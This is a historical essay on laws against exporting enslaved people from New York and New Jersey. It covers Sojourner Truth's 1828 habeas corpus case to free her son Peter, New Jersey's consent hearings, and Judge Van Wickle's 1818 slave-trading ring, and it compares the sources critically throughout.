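On 31 March 1817 the legislature re-enacted the export ban with amendments, in the same act that set 4 July 1827 as the day of freedom for everyone still enslaved for life. The growing practice of selling people out of the state was one reason for the act, according to the ABA Journal's *March 1, 1828*. But *The Gradual Emancipation Program, 1799 to 1848*, a history of the New York laws, describes the act as also giving slaveowners ten years' notice that the state would take away their permanent slaves.

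The youngest of these people were seventeen when the act passed and would be twenty-eight when it freed them, so the delay covered the years when they would sell for the highest prices in the South. If the act had freed everyone on the day it passed, owners would have had no time to sell them.

Slaveholders had shown that they would fight even slow emancipation. In January 1785 three assemblymen from Ulster County, in the Hudson Valley, joined members from other counties where Dutch families held many slaves in voting to postpone a bill for gradual abolition. Supporters of abolition probably had to accept the ten-year wait to get any general date for emancipation.

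Owners could also use the notice period lawfully, by keeping people's labor until 1827 or by bargaining with people who now knew when they would be free. John Dumont of New Paltz, in Ulster County, promised to free Isabella a year early but broke the promise, saying that her infected hand had kept her from doing enough work. Many owners freed people outright. In the six southern counties of the state, 43.9% of black people were free in 1800 and 85% in 1820. Manumission explains much of that rise, though sales to the South would also have increased the free share by reducing the number of slaves.

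The general emancipation date of 4 July 1827 freed parents before their children. Isabella, born in about 1797, became free that day, but her son Peter, born in 1818, was a term servant who owed work until he turned twenty-one in 1839. Free parents in New York could now go to court if an owner sent away children who were still bound to serve, a result the legislators may not have intended.

### How Peter came to be in Alabama

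Peter's case has two main sources. Isabella told her story to the writer Olive Gilbert, who published it in 1850 as the *Narrative of Sojourner Truth*, now online at Documenting the American South. The other source is the court papers, which Folts, an archivist at the New York State Archives, rediscovered in January 2022 while looking for examples of habeas corpus. They run to eight handwritten pages, according to The Independent's *Documents rediscovered* (2022). Bunk's *State Archives Find Sojourner Truth's Historic Court Case* lists the contents as Isabella's sworn statement, the writ, the reply from the man she accused and the order freeing her son.

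*Sojourner Truth* (Benton, 2017) reports that Dumont bought Isabella in 1810 for £70. In about 1826 he sold Peter to Eleazar Gedney of Newburgh for $20. That was a low but ordinary price for a child's remaining years of service in New York. In 1814 a buyer in Westchester paid $25 for a seven-year-old boy named France, who was to serve until 1835, and in 1809 another paid $57 for sixteen years of service from nine-year-old Jane White. Dumont therefore seems to have charged for a limited term of service rather than for life. The *Narrative* supports this, reporting that he sold Peter on the express understanding that the boy would soon return to New York and be freed at twenty-one.

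Even so, Dumont took a risk when he sold Peter. According to the *Narrative*, he first sold the boy to a "Dr. Gedney", who took him as far as New York City on the way to England. The 1813 act allowed owners to take servants on journeys only within the United States, so the trip to England would have been an illegal export unless the 1817 amendments had relaxed this rule. Gedney decided that Peter was too small to be useful and sent him back to Solomon Gedney, the doctor's brother. Solomon passed him on to their sister's husband, a planter named Fowler, who took him home to Alabama.

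None of these accounts records what Fowler paid, but the *Narrative* makes clear that Peter's mother thought he had gone as a slave. No professional dealer took part. Peter passed from a neighbor to two brothers and then to an in-law, and each transfer alone could have looked like a private family arrangement.

### The complaint and the bond

Isabella had walked away from Dumont's house late in 1826 with her baby daughter. Isaac Van Wagenen, who disapproved of slavery, took her in and paid Dumont $20 for the rest of her service and $5 for the child's. The $20 is close to the $27 in the earlier illustration for an adult's last year of service. Some months after Peter was sold, she learned that he was in the South. She went first to Dumont's wife, who mocked her, and then to the Gedneys' mother, who laughed and said Peter had gone to live with her own married daughter.

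A man whom Truth never named sent her to some local Quakers. They were already indignant about the sale, gave her a bed for the night and had her driven to Kingston, the county seat, with instructions to complain to the grand jury. She did not know what a grand jury was and twice approached the most impressive man she could see. Both men pointed her the right way, and she told her story to the jurors, who numbered 23 according to the New York Courts' *The Case That Made Sojourner Truth* (2026). A lawyer took her oath and gave her a writ for the constable at New Paltz, eight or nine miles away.

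The constable served it on the wrong Gedney brother, and Solomon escaped across the Hudson in a boat. He then consulted a lawyer, who told him to fetch Peter from Alabama or risk fourteen years in prison and a $1,000 fine. Neither penalty comes from the export clause, at least as it stood in 1813, so the lawyer may have been thinking of another charge, such as kidnapping. According to the *Narrative*, Gedney left in the fall and returned with Peter the following spring, still treating the boy as his property.

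The Ulster County Clerk's *Recognizance for Solomon Gidney* reproduces the bond Gidney then had to give. On 21 February 1828 he appeared before John Chipp, a justice of the peace, and acknowledged a debt of $500 to the people of New York, secured on his goods and land. He would owe nothing if he kept the peace and appeared at the county's next criminal court to answer the district attorney. The *Narrative* gives the sum as $600.

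In the *Narrative*, "Esquire Chip" told Isabella to wait for that court and assured her that she would receive half the money if Gedney got rid of the boy in the meantime. But the bond does not mention Peter, and the whole sum would have gone to the state. Chipp may have been thinking of the export fine, half of which went to whoever sued. Isabella was not interested in money and objected that Gedney could take her son away again before the court met. The wording of the bond justified her worry, since Gedney would have forfeited nothing by sending Peter back to Alabama, as long as he appeared for trial.

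### The habeas corpus hearing

A stranger asked Truth how she was getting on and directed her to the house of a lawyer she remembered as "Demain". Demain said he could produce Peter within twenty-four hours if she brought five dollars to pay the man who would fetch him. She walked ten miles to the Quakers at Poppletown, collected more than Demain had asked for and gave him all of it.

The court papers name her lawyers as Herman M. Romeyn and John Van Buren of Kingston, and "Demain" was presumably Romeyn. On 1 March 1828 they took her to Abraham Bruyn Hasbrouck, a Supreme Court commissioner, an official with some of a judge's powers. She asked him for a writ of habeas corpus, which would force Gedney to bring Peter before him and justify holding him. In a statement she signed with an X, she swore that Eleazar Gedney had sold Peter to Solomon, who had exported him. Peter had since been "in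 some of the Southern States with the knowledge of said Solomon Gedney" (quoted in Bunk).

In his written reply, Gedney denied that he owned Peter and avoided mentioning a sale or export, perhaps to protect himself from the criminal charge. This also left him without a reason for keeping the boy.

Gedney and Peter came before Hasbrouck on 14 March. In the *Narrative*'s account of the hearing, Peter cried out at the sight of his mother, denied that he knew her, and begged on his knees to stay with his master. He said Fowler's horse had caused the scar on his forehead and a carriage the one on his cheek, looking at Gedney as he answered. Isabella still identified him, and her lawyer argued that Gedney had broken the law by sending him out of the state. Hasbrouck accepted her evidence and ordered Peter's release. Folts describes both the hearing and the order under 14 March, while The Independent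 dates the order to the 15th.

Folts names the 1817 act as the ground for the order. Peter was a term servant, and Gedney had unlawfully removed him from the state, which cancelled the service Peter still owed. New York's penalty did more for the victim than Pennsylvania's. Under Pennsylvania's 1788 amendment, a child brought back this way would have remained a term servant, and Peter would have had eleven more years to serve. Instead, he went home with his mother. In 1839, the year his term would have ended, he began going to sea on whaling ships. His mother received a few letters from him but never saw him again.

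### Where the accounts differ

Accounts often confuse Peter's age. The *Narrative* says he was five when Dumont sold him, and many later accounts repeat this. His mother swore in March 1828 that he was nine, which agrees with the birth year of 1818 that Folts gives and makes him seven or eight at the sale. Her sworn statement is the better evidence, because she made it within about two years of the sale and the book came out more than twenty years later. The difference did not affect the legal argument, since on either version Peter was born after March 1817 and owed service to the age of twenty-one. The New York Almanack reports that she said he was born before 4 July 1799, which cannot be right, because she was then about two.

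The same article identifies Solomon Gedney as a doctor born in 1769, but the court papers call him Solomon W. Gedney, and that doctor's middle initial was H. In the *Narrative*, the doctor is Solomon's brother, who set off for England. Their mother was still alive in 1827, and her daughter had recently moved to Alabama with her husband. A man of fifty-eight is hard to fit into that family. The doctor in the *Narrative* was probably Eleazar, although the published summaries of the court papers do not say so.

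Reports also disagree about whom she took to court, and where. Rhoden's *New documents reveal abolitionist's court case to free her child from slavery* refers to a case against her former owner and to the "Albany Supreme Court". The papers are titled *People v. Solomon Gedney*, and Dumont, her former owner, was not the defendant. No jury tried the case, and it was not heard in Albany. Clerks filed the papers with the Supreme Court's Utica records, as the archival reference in Herndon's *Court Records From Sojourner Truth's 1828 Legal Battle to Free Her Son* (2022) shows, and those records later went to Albany.

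According to The Independent, Truth later remembered a hearing in open court in the autumn of 1828. The *Narrative* is closer to the court papers, placing Gedney's return in the spring and the meeting with Peter in an office, before a justice. Its dates are also more plausible than those in some modern summaries. The ABA Journal, for example, has Gedney retrieving Peter between the application of 1 March and the hearing of 14 March, but two weeks was very little time for a trip to Alabama and back that had apparently taken him months. Peter was more likely already in New York, or nearly there, when his mother signed her statement.

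The *Narrative* is the source of the order's best-known words, that Peter should have "no other master, no other controller, no other conductor, but his mother". They may be Truth's recollection of the decision rather than Hasbrouck's wording.

Folts's book records that Abigail Knight, a black woman, sued a white man in New York and won thirty-one years before Isabella did, although the New York Courts call Isabella the first black woman in the United States to do so. Isabella may have been the first to free a family member through such a suit, but researchers quoted in The Independent say there could be earlier cases they do not know of.

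### Why she could get him back

Hasbrouck had no authority over Fowler in Alabama. Habeas corpus works against whoever is holding the person, and it worked here because the criminal complaint had already led Gedney to bring Peter back to New York. Gedney was a landowner from a prominent family, related by blood and marriage to most of the other leading families nearby, and he could not easily abandon his land and family ties to avoid a court in Kingston. He could also undo the transfer because the buyer was his brother-in-law. A dealer who had sold a boy to a stranger at a New Orleans auction might have feared prison just as much and still had no way to find the boy.

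Isabella knew whom to accuse because she knew the people involved, and Gedney's mother told her where Peter was. Very few parents of exported children are likely to have known as much, especially if the seller used a middleman.

Her own freedom was just as important. Under the 1813 act, a slave could testify only for or against another slave in a criminal case. If that rule still applied, she could not have sworn a statement against Gedney before July 1827. Because she had also left Dumont's household, she could spend weeks walking between New Paltz, Kingston and Poppletown without asking an owner's permission. A mother enslaved for life in 1818 could have done almost nothing about the same loss.

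The Quakers gave Truth the money she lacked and told her where to complain. They had known about the sale before she came to them, but as far as the record shows, none of them had gone to court. The law offered half of a $250 fine to anyone who sued. Although the sale was common knowledge in the district, this reward had not been enough to start a case, and Peter's mother had to start it herself. None of these accounts reports that anyone ever claimed the reward from Gedney, or that he stood trial on the charge for which he had given bond.

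## New Jersey's consent hearings, 1788 to 1817

From 26 November 1788, sixteen years before it passed its gradual emancipation law, New Jersey allowed owners to take enslaved people out of the state if those people agreed to go. It did not ban removal outright in these years. Legislators copied much of the wording, including the private examination and the written record of consent, from an amendment Pennsylvania had passed eight months earlier. They revised the rule in 1798 and again in 1812, when owners who ignored it began to risk prison.

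### Three versions of the rule

Judges had restrained individual owners before 1788. The New Jersey Digital Legal Library's *The Law of Slavery in New Jersey*, a guide to the state's statutes and cases, lists *George v. De Klyn* (1785), in which the supreme court made an owner pledge not to remove the man suing him from the state. The New Jersey General Assembly's *A supplement to an Act, entitled, An Act to prevent the Importation* (1788) required consent before owners could send away slaves who had lived in the state for the previous twelve months. The rule was weaker than Pennsylvania's, requiring one justice of the peace instead of two and setting a fine of £20 instead of £75. An owner who moved to a neighboring state could take his slaves with him and pay nothing.

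The New Jersey General Assembly's *An Act respecting Slaves* (1798) weakened the rule further by extending that exemption to owners who moved anywhere in the United States. A farmer moving to Georgia could now take his slaves without their consent and not risk a fine. The act also dropped the penalty for sending a slave away without selling him.

The 1798 clause mentioned only slaves, but the term servants created by the emancipation law of 1804 were legally free, so an owner could argue that he needed nobody's consent to take them away. The New Jersey General Assembly closed this gap with *An Act supplemental to the act entitled An act respecting slaves*, passed on 1 February 1812, when the oldest term servants were seven.

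| | 1788 | 1798 | 1812 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who questioned the person | One justice of the peace | One justice of the peace | Two judges of the county's Court of Common Pleas |
| Who had to consent | Slaves | Slaves | Slaves and term servants |
| Who else had to consent for a minor | Any parents | Any parents | Any parents living in New Jersey |
| Penalty | £20 | $50 | $500 to $1,000, two to four years' hard labor, or both |
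| Owners exempt when they moved away | Those going to a neighboring state | Those going to any state | None |

The 1812 legislators also tried to prevent illegal removals. If anyone swore that an owner was about to take a person away without consent, a judge could order a constable to bring in both the owner and that person. If the judge found the suspicion reasonable, he had to make the owner give a bond of $500 to $2,000, with a New Jersey landowner as guarantor. The owner would forfeit the money if he or she sent the person away. Gedney's 1828 bond in Kingston contained no such condition.

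New Jersey's rule on journeys was also stricter than New York's. An owner who came home without a slave or term servant had ten days to explain the absence to two judges, if anyone demanded it. The penalty for failing to do so was $500 for a slave and $1,000 for a term servant, and whoever sued kept a third. The legislators did not explain why the penalty was double for term servants, but a term servant left in the South risked losing the freedom due at the end of the term.

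In the illustrative figures used earlier, an owner gained $416 by selling a term servant south ten years before the freedom date. The lowest fine was now larger than that, and a court could add prison. But an owner with a certificate of consent from the judges, which cost only $2.50, could send the person away lawfully, so legislators made the certificate more valuable when they raised the penalty.

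### What the certificate proved

The certificate contained the same details as Pennsylvania's and, for a term servant, the time left to serve. The two judges gave the person a copy and had three months to file the original with the county clerk, who entered it in his book of manumissions. A copy of that entry counted as evidence in any New Jersey court.

*Off the Record* (Drake 2015), a study of how the state's officials produced evidence, argues that judges cared more about recording what would hold up in a lawsuit than what happened at a hearing. Drake bases this mainly on certificates from 1818, which repeat a fixed formula. Each gives the date, the owner, the two judges, the person's name, age and consent, and finally the new owner and destination. The person consenting did not sign, even with a cross.

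Inside New Jersey the certificate mostly protected the owner. If someone accused him of an illegal removal, he could produce it as evidence of consent. A slave who had refused could not contradict it, because the 1798 act barred slaves from testifying against free people. The judges had little reason to look for reluctance, because the act paid them for making and filing a certificate and did not mention a fee for a hearing that ended in refusal.

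The person who had moved was more likely to need the certificate in the South, where New Jersey's rules of evidence did not apply. Southern courts sometimes freed people from New Jersey. *Prall v. Patton* (1809), summarized by the New Jersey Digital Legal Library, arose after a Maryland court freed two people whom a New Jersey man had sold. The buyer sued the seller to get his money back. A term servant with a copy of the certificate would have had better evidence than most, if he could keep the copy safe and find a lawyer.

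### Children whose parents were missing

In 1816 Abel Terrill of Elizabethtown wanted to take a thirteen-year-old named Mulford to New Orleans. Mulford was born in 1803, a year too early to be a term servant. Nobody knew who his father was, and his mother had already gone to New Orleans as a slave. He told two Essex County judges in private that he wanted to join her, and they approved the removal.

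The text of the 1812 act supports the judges, although Gigantino argues that they ignored the law by allowing a removal without a parent's consent. The act required the consent of parents "if any there be residing in this state", and Mulford had no parents known to be living there. The acts of 1788 and 1798 had only the words "if any there be", which seem to include a mother in Louisiana. By adding "residing in this state", the legislators made it easier to remove a child whose parents an owner had already taken away, and they did not provide for a guardian to speak for such a child.

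The judges' decision is harder to defend in the case of Peter, a nineteen-year-old enslaved for life whom John Tellarsk took from Essex County to New Orleans. Peter said that he had not seen his parents for ten or twelve years and did not know where they were. The act did not specify who should look for them or how thoroughly. The judges let Tellarsk take Peter without his parents' consent, though they might have been living a few miles away.

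Some of the children who gave consent were also too young for it to have meant much. New Jersey Slavery Records' *EVENTS*, an index of removal certificates from Middlesex County, includes one from February 1812 for Issabel, aged four. Two judges examined her before she left for Cayuga County, New York, with her mother, Kate, who also consented. That December, eight-year-old Anthony left Princeton for Cincinnati with only his own consent, since his certificate stated that he had no parents in New Jersey.

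### Families the hearings divided

A child could be taken far from home with a parent's consent. In September 1818 Willis Pope was preparing to move from Essex County to Huntsville, in the Alabama Territory. He took two brothers: Wilson, fifteen and enslaved for life, and Sim, a thirteen-year-old term servant due for freedom in 1830. Their mother, Margaret, approved the removal and stayed in New Jersey.

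Gigantino doubts that Margaret freely approved the move to Alabama. Essex County had a growing free black community, through which people could learn what slavery in the South was like, and Sim could easily lose his status there. It is unclear whether Pope owned Margaret. If he did, refusing would have meant defying a man who could sell her. Even if he did not, he still had her sons. Sim's certificate should have stated that he had about twelve years left to serve, and he would have had to keep his copy that whole time.

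When a mother was leaving the state, her parents and children had no say. Chloe, who lived in Newton, belonged to Ann Davison, the new wife of a New Orleans man. Chloe's son was a term servant who belonged to Lewis Phillips in Mount Hope, twenty-five miles away, and she saw him regularly. She consented to go with Davison to New Orleans, 1,300 miles away. The judges only had to establish that Chloe agreed. Pennsylvania limited how far an owner could separate a parent from a very young child, but New Jersey's three acts on removal contained no similar limit.

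### Moves that brought freedom closer

Some removals improved people's legal position. In 1815 Jane Carr took Charlotte, a five-year-old term servant, from Sussex County to Bucks County, Pennsylvania. Both of Charlotte's parents agreed, and the judges recorded that she would be free on 17 May 1831, her twenty-first birthday. Pennsylvania recognized that date, so the certificate worked as the legislators presumably intended.

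Joseph Hagaman, the Princeton doctor who took Anthony to Cincinnati, also took Mary and Bob, who were both thirteen and enslaved for life. Mary's mother, a free woman named Sableak, consented to the move. Ohio's constitution of 1802 banned slavery, and Gigantino interprets this to mean that Hagaman could keep the three only as apprentices, Mary until she was eighteen and the boys until they were twenty-one. Mary and Bob would therefore no longer be enslaved for life, and Anthony would be free four years earlier than in New Jersey. Gigantino warns that they also faced a greater risk from kidnappers, who could take them across the Ohio River into Kentucky.

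Sources differ on whether Nance left New Jersey with her daughter Jude in 1813. According to Gigantino, Simon Hillyer took both to New York that year, when Jude was twelve. New Jersey law held both for life. Gigantino writes that New York's act of 1817 freed Jude in 1826, at the age of twenty-five, and Nance on 4 July 1827. But the entry for Jude's certificate, New Jersey Slavery Records' *1813-04-03 Removal*, lists only Jude as moving and Nance as the mother who gave consent. Nance may therefore have stayed in New Jersey and remained enslaved.

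Jude may have had a right to freedom much earlier than 1826. The New York State Legislature set the age of twenty-five for children born "within this state", and Jude was presumably born in New Jersey. An act that the legislature passed on 9 April 1813, six days after the date on her certificate, fits her case better. It freed any slave brought in by someone coming to live in New York permanently, and it treated a stay of nine months as permanent. If Hillyer brought her in under that act and stayed, Jude was legally free while still a child, though someone would have had to tell her.

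### Could an enslaved person consent?

Gigantino found surviving records of nineteen removals in which an owner personally took people out of New Jersey, and he reports that 41% of such removals ended in Louisiana, Mississippi or Alabama. That figure cannot be a share of all nineteen, since seven would be 37% and eight would be 42%. He may have counted people instead of journeys, or left some cases out. The sample is also small, and clerks must have made other records that have not survived.

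Middlesex County's index of removal certificates lists ten from before 1818, four for New York, three for Ohio and three for Louisiana. The Louisiana certificates date only from August and September 1817, and all name Jacob Klady, who was about to start a plantation in Ouachita Parish. Fitzpatrick (2023) reports that the county's book holds 92 certificates in all, 77 of them connected to the slave-trading ring that Judge Jacob Van Wickle ran in 1818.

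Klady bought Dinah, Phillis and Ben from three different owners as he prepared to leave. New York required an emigrating owner to have held his slaves for ten years, but New Jersey set no minimum. A planter could buy enslaved workers there and take them south immediately, as long as each person consented before two judges.

No record survives of anyone refusing to go. Gigantino thinks people agreed because they expected violence if they did not, and he finds it hard to believe that anyone would willingly exchange a New Jersey farm for a Louisiana sugar plantation. The missing refusals are weak evidence of that fear, however, because the act required judges to file a certificate only when a person consented. An owner who expected a refusal also had no reason to arrange a hearing.

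The consequences of refusing are better evidence of coercion. As in Pennsylvania, anyone who refused went home with the owner, who could punish them or sell them to someone else in the state. Under New Jersey's act of 1798, grand juries could indict owners for cruelty, but the fine could not exceed $40 and the victim could not testify.

Some people still had reasons to consent to leaving. An owner who was moving away might sell anyone who stayed behind. In 1812 one owner advertised an eighteen-year-old woman because he was leaving New Jersey and did not want to take her, and in 1816 another offered a woman and her freeborn two-year-old for the same reason. Gigantino acknowledges that a few people may have gone because of lifelong ties to an owner. Mulford probably did want to see his mother, but he had to go to New Orleans to see her only because she was already enslaved there.

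Dinah seems to have used the hearing to bargain. She was nearly twenty-two and enslaved for life when Dr. William Van Deursen of New Brunswick sold her to Klady. Her certificate, dated 30 August 1817, records her statement that she preferred Klady to her present master. It also records Klady's promise to free her after fifteen years if she served him obediently and faithfully. New Jersey Slavery Records suggests that she negotiated this promise before agreeing to go. Three weeks later Phillis, who was twenty-two, consented in similar words, but her certificate contains no promise. The similar wording suggests that the judges used a stock phrase for the preference, but Dinah probably secured the promise herself.

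Klady's promise was a modest concession. At a discount rate of 10%, fifteen years of labor are worth about three-quarters as much as a lifetime's, so he gave up at most a quarter of the value of Dinah's work. The certificate did not mention any children she might have in Louisiana, who would be born slaves, or specify who would decide whether she had been obedient. A New Jersey court would have accepted the certificate as evidence of his promise, but Dinah would have been in Louisiana when the fifteen years ended in 1832.

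## The Van Wickle slave-trading ring of 1818

In the winter after Jacob Klady took Dinah, Phillis and Ben to Louisiana, Jacob Van Wickle, a Court of Common Pleas judge in the same county, Middlesex, began signing consent certificates for a much larger operation. His brother-in-law, Charles Morgan, was the main buyer, and Van Wickle's son Nicholas, acting as an agent, bought most of the people. By the end of October 1818 the group and its partners had sent more than a hundred black people out of New Jersey, most of them to Louisiana.

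### The buyer, the judge and the clerk

Morgan came from South Amboy, in Middlesex County, and had moved to Pointe Coupee Parish in Louisiana, possibly as early as 1801. He became the parish's first American sheriff, and in 1809 he held twenty-eight slaves there. In January 1818 he left his plantation with $45,000 in cash, planning to buy workers in Virginia and visit his family. Once in New Jersey, he decided to buy there instead. Drake, citing a letter Morgan published that summer in his own defense, thinks the lower prices persuaded him. At $300 each, the highest asking price in the state's newspapers, the money would have bought 150 people.

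Morgan's relatives were well placed to help. His sister Sarah had married Van Wickle in 1795, and Van Wickle could act as one of the two judges whose certificate the 1812 act required. Morgan's brother James had served in Congress from 1811 to 1813, according to New Jersey Slavery Records' *James Morgan (1756-1822)*. Morgan's lawyer, William P. Deare, was also the county clerk who entered the certificates in the official book.

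The ring's certificates from February to May name 64 people and list Nicholas Van Wickle, born in 1796, as the owner of 44 of them. Lewis Compton, Peter Hendry and James Brown supplied others. Listing Nicholas as the owner hid the sellers. Dinah's 1817 certificate names the New Brunswick doctor who sold her, but most of the ring's certificates don't show where the person had lived before.

The historian Jolyon Pruszinski writes in the Episcopal Diocese of New Jersey's *Jacob Van Wickle (1770-1854)* (2023) that the ring also kidnapped people, promised paid work to others, and bought free black people who were in jail because they had no papers. According to Gigantino, Van Wickle told those he examined that they would earn high wages in the South and come home safely.

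The buyers kept everyone at the judge's house in South River until a ship was ready. A Philadelphia newspaper compared the house to a garrison, which Van Wickle's friends denied. On 17 May 1818 a constable, John Voorhees, searched the kitchen and found a term servant whom Hendry had kidnapped. The boy went back to his lawful owner.

### Rachel, Rozenah and the others on paper

According to the certificate summarized in New Jersey Slavery Records' *1818-02-26 Removal Registration*, Nicholas Van Wickle presented a woman named Rachel, aged twenty-two, and her six-week-old daughter, Rozenah, to his father and a second judge, John Outcalt, on 26 February. The judges certified that Rachel had agreed to go to Pointe Coupee and serve Nicholas Van Wickle, Charles Morgan or both. Rozenah was a term servant and would have become free in New Jersey in January 1839. The 1812 act required a statement of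 how long she had left to serve, but the summary mentions none.

The judges did add a note for Charles, the eighteen-month-old son of a woman named Phillis (not the Phillis whom Klady bought). The Scarlet and Black Research Center's *Removal of Phillis and her son Charles to Louisiana* gives the full text, which ends with the note that the boy was to serve until he was twenty-five. He would have become free in the autumn of 1841. Phillis supposedly agreed to serve Morgan and Nicholas or "their heirs or assigns", so her consent also covered anyone they might sell her to.

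Two of the people were legally free. James Morgan freed a man named Simon on 11 February. The same day, Van Wickle and Outcalt certified that Simon wanted to go to Louisiana and work for James's brother Charles for two years, two months and eighteen days. Margaret Coven, "a free coloured woman", supposedly wanted to serve Charles for ten years. Free people needed no certificate under the 1812 act, but the certificates gave Charles a written claim to both people's labor.

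Gigantino found that Van Wickle approved the removal of thirteen term servants aged six weeks to nine years. He certified that the children had declared themselves willing "as far as they could answer". Gigantino overlooked a younger child. On 21 May the judges certified a woman named Nancy and her two-day-old son.

### The hidden passengers on the *Mary Ann*

After the legal African trade ended in 1808, a ship carrying slaves along the coast needed a manifest describing each of them. On arrival, customs officers compared the manifest with the people aboard to catch anyone smuggled in from abroad. Local Quakers complained to the customs officer at Perth Amboy that the manifest of Morgan's first ship, the brig *Mary Ann*, was false. The officer did not understand the complaint, according to Gigantino, but he failed to give Morgan proper papers, so Morgan got them from the New York customs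 office.

James Elain, a passenger, later described the voyage in a sworn deposition. He had expected to sail straight to New Orleans, but the *Mary Ann* left New York at eleven in the morning and soon anchored off Sandy Hook, at the mouth of the harbor. A smaller vessel brought thirty-six black people, Morgan, and William Lee, who was to command the brig. While the crew were loading, a lookout saw a revenue cutter, a customs patrol ship, less than four miles away. The crew hurried the new passengers below and stowed their luggage in the hold with them. An officer from the cutter came aboard and accused the captain of smuggling, but the manifest satisfied him and he left without searching the ship.

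Drake describes some of these events in a different order. In his summary of Elain's testimony, the crew of the *Mary Ann* hoisted a flag after the inspection to signal to a small vessel that it could safely bring more people. Both accounts would be right if the crew loaded people both before the cutter came and after it left.

The concealment is hard to reconcile with the certificates. If thirty-six people had freely agreed before two judges to go to Louisiana, Morgan could have shown them to the officer along with the papers, though he may have hidden them only because the manifest was defective. Some of them plainly did not want to go. Gigantino reports that Morgan tied up one man and carried him aboard himself.

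### When the ships sailed

The indictments that followed, held by the New Jersey State Archives, date the *Mary Ann*'s departure to 10 March 1818, as does Elain. Drake writes that the brig left Sandy Hook on the 11th, which could be the next stage of the same voyage.

Accounts differ on when the second ship, the *Thorn*, sailed. Gigantino identifies the small vessel of 10 March as the *Thorn*, a Perth Amboy sloop, and writes that it then took on thirty-nine more people and reached New Orleans shortly after the *Mary Ann*. In the indictments, the *Thorn* sailed with a separate group of people on 25 May. The ring's certificates, which run until 23 May, support the later date, as do several witnesses who described people leaving Van Wickle's house on the 25th. Elain gave his deposition in New Orleans on 22 May, so the *Mary Ann* had arrived before the *Thorn* left. The sloop may well have made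 both trips, eleven weeks apart.

### Why the totals differ

Historians and local researchers have counted different things.

| What was counted | People |
|---|---|
| Named in the ring's certificates, February to May | 64 |
| Named in the ring's certificates, October | 13 |
| Carried on the *Mary Ann*, March | 36 |
| Carried on the *Thorn*, May | 39 |
| Carried on the *Schoharie*, October | 48 |
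| Lost Souls Memorial Project's total | At least 137 |

Gigantino counted 75 people in the certificates, of whom 60 were enslaved for life, 13 were term servants and 2 were free. The *Mary Ann* and the *Thorn* also carried 75 people between them, but the two groups were probably not the same. The New Jersey Slavery Records summaries list only 64 people for the months when these ships sailed and 77 for the whole year. Gigantino's total is much closer to 77, so he seems to have included October. Fitzpatrick attributes 77 certificates to the ring, but that figure appears to be the number of people, because mothers and small children often shared a document.

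This leaves some passengers with no certificate. The certificates dated before the *Mary Ann* sailed cover thirty-one people, five fewer than it carried. One of the five was Claus, a term servant of Compton's who appears in the indictments but not in the certificates. The *Thorn* carried six more people than its certificates cover.

The figure of 137 comes from the Lost Souls Memorial Project, a nonprofit that commemorates the victims. It must include people taken later in the year. On 26 October the ring put forty-eight people on a third ship, the *Schoharie*, at Perth Amboy, according to the Episcopal Diocese of New Jersey (2024). The three ships together carried 123 people. The other fourteen may include people whom Compton took overland that November.

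Both figures are correct, but they count different groups. Van Wickle certified roughly 75 people, while the ring removed at least 137 in all. The Middlesex book has no certificates for most of those on the *Schoharie*, so anyone relying on it alone would miss a large part of the trade.

### Reasons to doubt the certificates

The judges named in the certificates did sign them, so Drake does not think the documents were forgeries. He doubts the dates, the owners' names and the ages. The published summaries provide more evidence on each point.

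Deare entered the first batch of certificates in the county's book on 20 May, ten weeks after the *Mary Ann* had sailed. Drake asks whether the judges wrote them in February, as they claimed, or much later. The delay alone proves little, because all but a few of the certificates met the act's three-month limit for filing. But when Van Wickle and Outcalt certified on 21 March that a boy named Aaron could move to New York State, Deare recorded it that day.

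The dates when Deare recorded the ring's certificates are more suspicious. He entered the first batch three days after the constable searched Van Wickle's house, and the rest of the spring certificates on 15 June, two days after the court issued a warrant for Morgan's arrest. It looks as if Van Wickle filed the papers when he needed protection. He probably did not invent all of them then, because Captain Lee had some to show a New Orleans court whose proceedings began in May. Papers first written in New Jersey on 20 May could hardly have arrived in time.

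At least one document records an examination that could not have taken place on its stated date. The county's book contains a list, dated 23 April, of young children sent to Louisiana. The list includes Harriet Jane, aged three, and Hercules, aged two, who had left on the *Mary Ann* six weeks earlier.

The certificates are also unreliable about who owned whom. On five of them Deare noted that someone had erased Nicholas Van Wickle's name and written in that of Compton, Hendry or another seller. The judges may have prepared the forms in advance with Nicholas's name and corrected them later, or the partners may have wanted to change who appeared responsible. An October certificate calls a fourteen-year-old boy named Peter a "female slave". A judge could easily make that mistake when copying a form, but not when questioning the boy in person.

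For anyone under twenty-one, the law required the consent of any parents living in New Jersey, and almost anyone younger than fourteen in the spring of 1818 was a term servant. Overstating someone's age by a year or two could therefore remove the need for parental consent or make a term servant appear to be enslaved for life.

The recorded ages fit this suspicion. Of the thirty people in the spring certificates who were enslaved for life and supposedly at least twenty-one, eighteen were listed as twenty-one or twenty-two. The certificates list nobody aged twenty and nobody between ten and thirteen, but four people aged fourteen. Some clustering would be expected because planters wanted young adults. But an observer in New Orleans wrote that some of the *Mary Ann*'s passengers listed as twenty-five were evidently no more than fourteen or fifteen.

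Van Wickle had an easier method for those he admitted were minors. Of the eighteen teenagers in the spring certificates, he recorded sixteen as having no parents in New Jersey. The judges in Essex County had accepted the same statement from Mulford and Peter, perhaps in good faith. Sixteen such cases in four months are much harder to believe, particularly because Van Wickle's relatives were buying the teenagers.

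### Captain Lee's acquittal

Federal officials in New Orleans seized the *Mary Ann* and charged Lee with falsifying its manifest, arguing that his passengers could not be the people he had described. Lee admitted tricking five people into coming aboard, and other trial evidence indicated that Morgan and Compton had physically forced at least five. These may have been the five without certificates, though nothing proves it. Elain testified that the brig's owner, J. Plummer, had threatened him to keep him from giving evidence against the captain.

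Lee argued that Van Wickle had approved every removal. He produced the certificates, and the jury found him not guilty. New Jersey's legislators had made the certificates evidence only in their own state's courts, and the New Orleans trial concerned whether the manifest was accurate, not whether the passengers had consented. But the certificates also gave the passengers' ages, so a captain accused of inventing the ages on his manifest could point to a judge's signature. The people who could have contradicted the judge were by then enslaved in Louisiana.

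Drake concludes that the jury preferred official papers to an eyewitness. That is plausible, although jurors in a city that depended on slave labor may have needed little persuading. On 14 July, the *New Orleans Chronicle* remarked that New Jersey slaves seemed "peculiarly adapted to this market", especially those bearing Judge Van Wickle's mark. The writer may have been mocking the judge. Several newspapers in other states reprinted the remark.

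### Seventeen indictments

A Middlesex grand jury began indicting members of the ring in early June. Those charged included Nicholas Van Wickle, Hendry, Brown, the master of the *Thorn*, and a constable named James Edgar. Some of the charges were in the Court of Common Pleas, where Jacob Van Wickle was a judge. The seventeen indictments against Morgan went to a higher criminal court.

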